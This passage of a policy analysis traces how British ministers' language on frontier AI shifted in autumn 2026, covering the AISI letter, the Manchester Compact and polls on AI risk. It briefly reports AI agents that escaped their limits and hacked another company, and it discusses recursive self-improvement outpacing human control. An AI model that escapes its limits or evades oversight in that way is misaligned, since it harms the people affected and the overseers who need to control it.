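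Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law but guarantees the bill no time afterwards. The bill's second reading, when MPs could have debated it and voted on its principle, was due on Friday 13 November. There is no known record of a debate that day. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) refers to a debate held six days later, which implies that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill. It is unclear whether somebody objected to the bill, time ran out, or Sobel postponed it. Any of these would be normal for such a bill.

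### "Loss of control" appears in October

The government kept its options open for the rest of September. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had published an article on the subject in *The Times* but had not sent a letter about it to cabinet colleagues, and that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 8 October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

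Four days later, Narayan (2026) went further in a second written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, saying that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. He used the phrase "loss of control", which he had not used in the September statement, and said ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, could better protect people against such risks, possibly through the reporting of near misses. He also wanted British hardware experts to explore how outsiders could verify companies' claims about their systems.

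He also announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, after talks with the companies and the American government about keeping its pre-release access. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models being tested and did not mention Anthropic.

In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but argued for institutions as well as laws. He said that Parliament's early laws on child labour had achieved little until the state created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He presented AISI, with more than a hundred technical specialists, as the modern equivalent. However, AISI has no legal power to enter a laboratory, which weakens the comparison.

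Narayan also said Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". The transcript spells the term as two words, as Trump had begun to do three weeks earlier, so Narayan may have been making a forecast or just using the new American name for AI.

The next day Byrne's committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then from four AI companies, and finally from AISI and senior officials. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne complained that officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

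### From a committee report to a warning in twelve days

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its conclusions on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. AISI relied on voluntary cooperation, so it had no guarantee of seeing a model before release, hearing about an incident, or being able to act if it disagreed with a company about safety. The committee proposed targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. On 19 November Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, opened the Commons debate that Davies described. He asked for binding rules on the most powerful systems, and for Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead international cooperation.

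On Friday 27 November Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, gave an MP a written answer about the government's plans for the G20 presidency. He wrote that AI would be central to it and that the government wanted to address the most critical risks "to drive adoption and enable growth". The full priorities would come after the G20 summit in Miami, where the United States would hand over the presidency. Elmore gave no hint that the prime minister was about to make an announcement.

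That same day a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, and officials took some services offline. On Saturday Burnham spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to Sir Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind. On Sunday he received a four-page letter from AISI.

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, were mainly concerned about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds more capable AI without any human involvement. They wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it if companies stayed on their current course.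 Self (2026), in *Burnham: AI is nearing a ‘dangerous tipping point’*, quotes their warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

Some of the British government's evidence came from AI companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares, and Anthropic's figure that AI had led 26% of its research and development. These figures show how much work the companies give to AI, but don't directly show how much faster the next model will arrive.

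On Monday afternoon, Burnham read two passages of the letter to the Liaison Committee. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". Narayan's comment on extinction followed. Lynch (2026) wrote only that the minister had "suggested" he was worried about the possibility, which is weaker than the headline, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. The remark still went beyond Burnham's evidence, because AISI had warned of "significant consequences for harm" without saying how bad the harm could be.

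### How different were the two statements?

| | Narayan's written statement, 7 September | Burnham's evidence and announcements, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A significant risk, *if* capabilities outrun the means of control | AISI believes that capabilities could outrun control on the current course |
| Uncertainty | Near-certainty that good practice would have prevented the incidents | AISI is highly uncertain, and proof may come too late to be useful |
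| Benefits | First, as an opportunity that Britain must seize | After the warning, and as one of four principles |
| Action | Cyber defence, biosecurity and a team for responding to AI incidents | An international compact, a cabinet committee and more cyber defence |

The two positions on control are closer than the headlines suggested. In September Narayan said that if AI advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it, it "could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security". In November AISI's directors thought that AI could advance faster than those techniques. Nobody in either document said that loss of control was likely.

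The treatment of uncertainty changed more. Ministers had previously mentioned uncertainty about superintelligence but concluded only that the possibility should be taken seriously. De Zoete and Burnikell argued that this uncertainty was a reason to act early, because a government that waited for proof might get it only after the acceleration had begun. Sunak had made a similar argument in 2023, while resisting quick regulation.

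Burnham was still interested in AI's benefits. He told the committee he did not want to create a sense of doom, and talked about health research and productivity. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his quoted remarks begin with health care, jobs and growth, then turn to the danger.

Part of the contrast also comes from who was speaking and why. Narayan was reporting past incidents to Parliament in a text that several departments had probably cleared. Burnham, as prime minister, wanted to persuade other governments to negotiate a treaty, so he had to explain why it was urgent. But this doesn't explain why he raised recursive self-improvement, which Narayan had not mentioned in either of his written statements.

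The government's actions at home changed less than its language. In September Narayan had listed £115 million for biosecurity and for responding to incidents involving AI agents. By November the Budget had added £500 million for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham promised an amendment to the cyber-security bill, but it would commit the government only to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services. The government did not announce on either date a legal duty on the companies that build advanced AI to keep it under control.

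### Four principles and ten gaps

As Burnham described them to the committee, the principles of the Manchester Compact are:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. **Transparency.** Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know the risks.
3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps by working inside the laboratories.
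4. **AI for good.** Developers maximise the benefits and keep their models away from "bad actors".

Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will sign the compact at their summit in November 2027. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami meeting, which is the easiest promise in the plan to check.

Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed many of those in his committee's report. The table compares the principles with the ten gaps the committee found in British policy.

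| Gap in British policy | Nearest principle | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | None | No match |
| No legal power to obtain models for testing | Verification | Partly: experts could check, but Burnham did not propose a power to compel access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Verification | Closely |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside companies | Control | Partly: Burnham wanted control "at every level" |
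| No safety evidence required before release | Transparency | Partly: openness, but no test to pass |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Transparency | Closely, except that Burnham did not say "mandatory" |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Control | Partly: somebody can "intervene", but he did not say who |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | AI for good | Partly: keep models from bad actors |
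| Inadequate liability and redress | None | No match |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | None | No match |

Byrne's claim is fair for the subjects that the two lists cover, but the lists differ over compulsion. The committee wanted Parliament to give the state powers, while Burnham described outcomes that governments and companies should bring about. This is partly because a domestic report can recommend a statute, whereas an international compact usually starts with principles. The committee's plan also includes a global convention.

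The gap concerning work inside companies matters most for the danger Burnham described. If AI improves itself during development, the critical events could happen before there is a product to release, and a test at release would come too late. His phrase "at every level" could cover this, but it is too vague to be sure.

The fourth principle also creates a problem that Burnham did not resolve. Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the models. After that, nobody can restrict them to good actors. Narayan had acknowledged in October that the open distribution of capable models made it impossible for Britain to act as an "isolated island".

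### Burnham's own explanation

In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript that Byrne (2026) published, the prime minister said his intervention had come from conversations with leading AI companies, from AISI and from talks with other leaders. He said that while preparing for the G20 he had started to hear comments pointing to "a change in our posture". He also cited a rise in cyberattacks.

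This is useful evidence, but the prime minister has reasons to prefer some explanations to others. He looks responsible if he acted on expert advice and requests from allies. He has less reason to say that backbenchers pushed him into the change, or that he wanted a theme for a summit he was going to host.

The change of prime minister probably contributed to the change in tone, since Burnham gave the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table. But the same government and the same minister had made the reassuring statement in September, so something else must have changed during the autumn.

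### Incidents and expert advice

If incidents drove the change, ministers would have become more worried soon after each one, and about the kind of danger it revealed. September fits this pattern well. Narayan wrote his statement in response to agents that had escaped their limits, and most of the measures in it concerned security.

This explanation fits November badly. Burnham said the attack on the DWP was "enabled using AI tools", but the authorities had not yet identified the attackers, and nobody suggested that an AI system had escaped from its operators. The attack made Burnham's warning more vivid but was not evidence for its main claim. The same is true of his statement that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human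 control, calls for global action* (2026) describes this as a rise in attacks, but Burnham referred to *reported* attacks, which can also rise because victims have become more alert.

The United States is a rough comparison. The best-known incidents involved American companies, and Trump responded by ridiculing people who feared catastrophe. Incidents therefore don't determine what a government will say, although Trump is an unusual leader and one comparison is weak evidence.

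The expert advice explanation can be tested more precisely. If it is right, new ideas in the advice should appear in official language, and they did. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote about AI that builds better AI, and Burnham read their words aloud the next day. His office used the term "Recursive Self Improvement" in its announcement. ABC News quoted him saying that the prospect had come much closer "in recent months", which would explain why ministers had not raised it in September.

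The letter arrived on Sunday, and by Monday Burnham had four principles, a name for the compact and a new cabinet committee. No government prepares all that in a day, so the work must have begun earlier. Burnham also said he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. AISI had probably been giving him similar advice for some time, and the letter put it in a form he could publish. He may have requested the letter for that reason. AISI is part of the government and becomes more important as the perceived danger grows, so it is not a disinterested adviser. But its directors stressed their uncertainty, which an organisation that only wanted attention would not do.

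Britain is unusual in having such an adviser. ABC News reported that AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

### Parliament and the public

If parliamentary pressure caused the change in tone, ministers should have moved towards what MPs were demanding, and only after MPs had demanded it. The government rejected the largest demand, for a ban. It was more receptive to the smaller ones, but the dates don't show that these originated with MPs. Narayan mentioned independent verification and the reporting of near misses on 12 October, the day before Byrne's committee held its hearing and five weeks before it published its report. The committee may have strengthened ideas that were already circulating in government.

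The letter from the 70 MPs and peers is more likely to have influenced the government. On 11 September they asked for international action through the G20, and later that month Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he wanted to lead such action and make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency. Campaigners had been asking for something similar since the summer, when PoliticsHome published *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. But Burnham was about to host the G20 as prime minister and needed a subject for it anyway. He adopted the signatories' proposal to work through the G20, but not the policy they wanted.

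Parliament had a clearer effect on when and where ministers spoke. Questions and committee hearings repeatedly made them explain themselves, and Burnham chose the Liaison Committee for his main announcement. According to the committee's transcript, the fifteen members that day included Onwurah, Byrne and Sobel. Burnham told the chair that he had "something significant to say about AI" before Byrne asked about AI that improves AI, so Byrne's question did not prompt the announcement.

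The influence of public opinion is harder to assess from official documents. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since July, but he didn't say for whom, and a prime minister hears more from officials, journalists and MPs than from the average voter. If ministers had mainly been responding to the public, they would probably have talked about what people notice in their own lives. Narayan did so in his October speech, which covered jobs, children's futures and sexual deepfakes. He said he understood why people were anxious and promised that working people would not bear the cost of change. But Narayan did not mention public opinion in either written statement, and in November Burnham chose to emphasise recursive self-improvement, a term that few voters can have been using. Public concern may have made it safer for Burnham to speak about AI without determining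 which risks he emphasised.

### Companies and the G20

Burnham said that some people in the AI companies had told him "intervention is needed". Some independent evidence supports this. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for more government oversight in the United States, and around the time Burnham gave evidence, The Straits Times reported in a headline that Amodei had outlined a "speed limit" on AI improving itself.

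The policy mostly suits the companies, as it would if they had shaped it. Burnham asked them to be transparent and responsible and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation, but imposed no legal requirement. This is weak evidence of their influence, because a government with no power over companies based in California might have done the same without any lobbying. The companies were also divided over what the rules should be. After the October hearing, Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants" on the question, and he told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. The redactions don't necessarily mean that Anthropic opposes rules, since a company can sincerely want them and still dislike disclosure.

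The companies' influence is also difficult to separate from AISI's. The Institute tests models that companies let it see, and its letter relied partly on figures they supplied. AISI and Amodei were therefore not fully independent sources when they gave Burnham the same warning.

The G20 presidency explains the form of the announcement well. A government about to host wants a theme, a proposal and a named agreement, and Burnham supplied all three shortly before the handover in Miami. He had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda. But the presidency doesn't explain the alarm, since he could have chosen adoption or access to AI as his theme, as India did for its summit. It doesn't explain the date either. Three days before Burnham set out his principles, Elmore told an MP that full details would come after Miami. Elmore's officials may not have known about the plan,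 or may have been keeping it secret, and the "full details" could still follow. But The Straits Times reported Burnham's view that the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit, which suggests that he thought the matter had become more urgent.

Incidents best explain why the government spoke in September, and expert advice best explains what was new in November. The G20 gave Burnham a reason to turn that advice into an international proposal. Companies probably reinforced the advice, while Parliament made it harder for ministers to stay quiet. There is least evidence that public opinion played a part. This ranking depends on documents the government chose to publish, so a private memo from October could easily change it.

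### Too weak or too alarmed?

Most of the criticism during the autumn was that the government was doing too little. Byrne said in October that "we cannot proceed this way", and Lake complained that regulation had not kept pace with the systems. Sobel and his supporters wanted a ban. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also called for immediate action, but mainly on discrimination, privacy and redress. Byrne welcomed Burnham's principles, then asked whether the companies would accept them. Burnham described his conversations with the companies but did not cite a power to make them comply.

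Narayan's September statement provides the best support for the opposite criticism. If ordinary precautions would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, the incidents were evidence more of careless testing than of uncontrollable systems. AISI's directors were also uncertain whether AI could ever improve itself without people. Someone could reasonably conclude that Burnham should have demanded better security and waited for firmer evidence before talking about a tipping point. But AISI argued that firm evidence may not arrive in time. That argument is strong if self-improvement could be fast and hard to reverse, but much weaker if governments would have several years to respond.

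In September, before Burnham had announced his approach, Trump rejected it entirely, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". By late November, after meeting Xi, Trump was talking about "joint guardrails" himself. Burnham described his principles to the committee as the start of a conversation about global guardrails, and said he was using "President Trump's phrase". Burnham had a practical reason to borrow it, because the G20 works by consensus and the United States could block the compact.

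## How worried is the public?

British ministers said little about public opinion when they changed their tone in autumn 2026, although polls showed plenty of worry. In the United States, where polls are most frequent, nearly three in four people were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Even more were worried about misinformation and privacy. Far more Americans wanted safety standards than wanted AI companies to stop work. Optimism was much more common in China and India.

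### American polls in September 2026

Americans answered these polls during a month of warnings about AI. About two months earlier, news had broken that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company. Early in September, a researcher left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, as Landymore recounts in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

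Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a poll by *Politico* and Public First found that 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% thought it almost certain.

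Other pollsters asked about the speed of development. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) puts the share who hold that view at 64%, citing a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. The table paraphrases the questions.

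| Pollster | When, and whom they asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, for *Politico* | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| CBS News | Published 18 September; Americans | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it, but don't stop it |
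| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults, online and by telephone | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September; adults nationwide | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |

People can be concerned about a danger without expecting it, as Sunak was in 2023 about losing control of AI. When The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 voters in late May and early June 2026, only about a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The poll came before the news about OpenAI's agents, so the share may have been higher by September. Still, many of the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll probably think humanity will survive.

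About half of the people in the *Politico* poll thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill everyone meant it, while 26% thought they were advertising their products. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in those leaders. These results are compatible, because a person can believe an executive's warning that a product might be lethal and trust that executive less for continuing to build it.

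### Which dangers do people fear most?

Quinnipiac University asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and autonomous agents for 33%. Respondents had to choose, and some who chose humans will have feared both, so the 33% doesn't include everyone who fears autonomous AI. CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

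The 52% also doesn't show that most people care more about present harms than future ones. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen is worried about both human misuse and human survival. But the result suggests that a minister who talks about criminals and hostile states addresses a more common fear than one who talks about recursive self-improvement, as Burnham did in November.

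The best comparison of extinction with everyday harms comes from a survey in which YouGov, an online polling company, asked Americans about technology in general:

| Effect of technology | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | 84% |
| Personal privacy | 83% |
| Children's development | 79% |
| Government surveillance | 76% |
| A technology ending the human race | 41% |

About twice as many people were concerned about misinformation as about extinction. Both figures come from the same survey, so the gap can't come from a difference between pollsters. However, the questions were not limited to AI, and saying that a technology *will cause* the end of the human race is a stronger claim than saying it *could threaten* human survival. These differences may explain why 41% is so much lower than Quinnipiac's 73%.

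Many people also expect AI to reduce employment, although fewer fear for their own jobs. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) puts the share who feared for their own jobs at 30%. In April 2025, these figures were 56% and 21%.

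The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, got a higher figure from a similar question in its survey of 1,330 citizens between 17 February and 20 March. Among those with jobs, 41% were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. The figure may be higher because the question covered shorter hours as well as lost jobs.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, raised both worries with the reporters. He said his main concern was self-driving trucks, then brought up the film *The Terminator*.

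Trump put the danger of losing to China first, but slightly fewer than half of Americans considered competition with China a highly important aim for AI policy. That was the lowest share for any of the six aims Ortutay and Sanders describe. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

### Has worry grown since 2023?

Public concern about AI has grown, but not steadily. The Pew Research Center, an American non-profit pollster, has regularly asked whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. It was still 50% in June 2025, when only 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup, another pollster, found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, and was still 31% in 2025.

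Fear of extinction also fell before it rose again. On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race". 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, the total was 43%. It was 36% by the end of 2024, in a survey of 1,110 adults described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and back to 43% by June 2025, according to YouGov.

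Concern appears to have risen further by 2026, but only among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned in 2026, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates became much less worried, the national figure has probably passed its 2023 level.

Some of this growth came before July 2026, when the public learned that agents had escaped from OpenAI, so the incident can't explain all of it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. The share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%.

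The incident also did not obviously change how people judged AI's effect on their own lives. In September, 53% expected it to do them more harm than good, a share Quinnipiac University described as little changed since March. People may judge the AI they encounter at work or school separately from the agents they hear about in the news, so their opinion of one could worsen while their opinion of the other stayed the same.

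### Why did liberals become more worried than conservatives?

The size of the party gap depends heavily on the question. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no gap, with 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents thinking AI at least somewhat risky for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a large gap in a poll conducted for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI very serious.

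| Opinion in 2026 | Democrats, or Harris voters | Republicans, or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Development should pause | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| "I am worried about losing my job or hours to AI" | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
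| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The second and third rows compare 2024 Kamala Harris voters with Trump voters, and the other rows compare supporters of the two parties. Americans largely agree that AI carries risks, but they disagree more about how serious the risks are and whether development is too fast. There are exceptions, such as when Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

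Trump is the obvious explanation for the split. He returned to office in January 2025 and has opposed new regulation of AI. Many voters follow their own party's leader or react against the other party's, so liberals might have become more worried about AI because Trump was promoting it.

Some evidence doesn't fit this well. In October 2025, nine months into Trump's term, Clearer Thinking, which runs psychological studies, measured how worried Americans were about 16 possible problems with AI. It found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. Trump's voters had not adopted his view of extreme risk either. A week before he ridiculed people who thought AI would "kill us all", 60% of his voters thought there was at least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity.

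Fear of losing work may also be part of the explanation. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to have this fear, and people who expect AI to harm them personally may be readier to believe that it could cause greater harm. Left-wing legislators around the world were also more likely than right-wing ones to describe AI as a threat to workers, so the American division isn't purely a reaction to one president. But fear about jobs can't easily explain why liberals and conservatives were almost equally worried about extinction in 2023, unless that fear arose later.

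The incidents and warnings of 2026 should have alarmed people of every political view, so on their own they don't explain why conservatives' level of worry didn't change. The news could have made conservatives more worried while Trump made them less worried, with the two effects cancelling out. A poll of the same people before and after July 2026 could test this. Comparing 2023 with 2026 isn't enough, because it doesn't show when liberals changed their minds.

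Most likely, Trump turned a shared worry about AI into a partly political one, and the issue of jobs made that easier. But AI is not yet clearly a partisan issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### Age, sex and experience with AI

Age has no consistent effect on worry about AI. Ortutay and Sanders report more concern about the pace of development among Americans under 30 than among those over 60. But CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May and found that younger people were less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, though most people of every age expected it.

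CBS News suggested that younger people might be less pessimistic about jobs because they know AI better. But in two surveys, people more familiar with AI were more worried about extinction. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late-2024 survey that MarketingProfs described, the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% overall.

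It is therefore a mistake to assume that people fear extinction because they don't understand the technology. But the surveys don't show that using AI makes people more afraid, because people who already think AI is important, whether good or bad, are probably more likely both to try it and to read about its dangers.

Women tend to be somewhat more negative about AI than men. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,001 registered voters in April and found that 60% of women without a college degree viewed AI unfavourably, about the same as the 61% of Democrats and slightly below the 64% of independents. In the Clearer Thinking study, only being a woman and being spiritual noticeably predicted concern, and both effects were small. All the characteristics together accounted for 8% of the differences in concern, so knowing a voter's age, sex and politics would help little in predicting how much they worry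 about AI.

### Britain

The British government has tracked public attitudes since 2021 in a survey called *Public attitudes to data and AI*. By 2023 more people said they could explain what AI was, but the words they used to describe their feelings about it included "scary" and "worried". Job losses topped their list of risks. The government therefore knew the public was uneasy when Sunak told people not to lose sleep over extinction.

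In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed 3,513 people about particular uses of AI. Attitudes varied by use. Most people saw benefits in using AI to help detect cancer, for example, while roughly three-quarters were worried about driverless cars. Two-thirds said they had encountered some form of harm from AI at least a few times, most often false information, financial fraud or deepfakes. The survey covered present harms, so it can't show how many Britons feared extinction.

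Polls in 2026 suggest that the mood has worsened. Ipsos (2026) reported in September that anxiety about technology as a whole had reached a record level in Britain. Worry about AI specifically is also rising, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported on 2 October that three in five people in Britain did not think well of the largest AI companies.

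Public dislike of AI hasn't stopped people from using it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons used AI every week, and that their concerns centred on privacy and trust. The popularity of chatbots is therefore poor evidence that the public welcomes AI. People may use chatbots because their employers expect them to, or because it is convenient.

Privacy and trust are also very different concerns from recursive self-improvement, which Burnham warned about in November. That danger may matter more than anything in these surveys, but they contain no evidence that voters had asked him to put it first.

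### The European Union

The European Commission polled people in every member state in spring 2024 for its Eurobarometer survey *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*. Of those polled, 62% viewed robots and AI at work positively, and 70% thought they improved productivity. But 66% thought they took people's jobs, so many must have held this view while still viewing the technology positively. Most respondents (84%) also thought that AI needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency at work.

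Opinion also varies among EU member states. In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries, about ten of them in the EU, the same question it asks Americans about whether they are more concerned or excited about AI. About half of Italians and Greeks were more concerned than excited, similar to the American share and well above the 25-country median of 34%.

Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. In the same year, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the EU's AI Act. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026.

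### Is there less worry where there is more optimism?

Attitudes to AI often differ widely between countries. Ipsos asked adults in 32 countries in 2024 whether products and services that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, as did 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, but only 39% agreed in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. In Pew's 25-country survey, which did not include China, concern in India was well below the median. South Koreans were the least worried, with 16% more concerned than excited.

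The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found a similar division when they surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In emerging economies, including China and India, 57% of respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

The same person can be both optimistic and worried about AI, though. In the KPMG survey, 73% of people reported benefits from AI and 79% were concerned about its risks. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that 63% of Americans told Ipsos that products and services using AI made them nervous, and 63% also expected to use AI tools more in future. In Japan, by contrast, people have been among the least nervous in Ipsos surveys without being especially enthusiastic.

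People in China and India may be optimistic about AI partly because many have seen their living standards rise alongside new technology and expect AI to continue the improvement. Trust in government probably helps too, because people who think a risk is being managed competently, rightly or not, have less reason to worry about it. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans.

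In China, the Party's control of the media is another possible cause, since for years most official coverage presented AI as a source of growth. The *Qiushi* essay on human survival appeared in November 2026, after all of these surveys. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise something their government promotes.

Ipsos asked about AI products and services, so its results don't prove that Chinese or Indian people are less afraid of losing control of AI. Someone could like a translation app and still fear superintelligence. Public optimism fits the Indian government's emphasis on access and makes it easier for both governments to promote AI. But the Ipsos figures don't show that the public opposes international safety rules.

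### What do people want governments to do?

Americans' strongest preference is for mandatory standards. Quinnipiac University found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant slower progress. Because both pollsters mentioned the slowdown, this support means more than agreement with a general statement that AI should be safe.

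British opinion is similar. In the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that the government or a regulator be able to stop the use of a product that posed a serious risk. Burnham's proposal for independent checks therefore partly matches what people want, but the public also wants the state to have the power to compel companies, which he did not propose.

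Most Americans want slower AI development, but they are divided about a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% of respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. In the *Politico* poll, 48% thought existing AI was good enough and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. The polls offered different choices, which probably explains much of the gap between 30% and 48%. A pause was also popular before the recent incidents. In April 2023, 69% of Americans surveyed by YouGov supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

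Two campaign groups have polled the public specifically on stopping superintelligence. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI and found 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, while 87% favoured a law requiring developers to prove their systems were safe before release. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn, and 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Both groups want a ban, so they had an interest in the results, but the figures suggest Sobel's bill was less eccentric to the public than its treatment in Parliament implied.

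The American figure combines support for two policies, since someone who would accept superintelligence once it was proven safe does not want the permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill. The British result is also ambiguous, because people who supported both a ban and a law requiring proof of safety may have seen the law as a second-best option, or may have wanted more caution in general.

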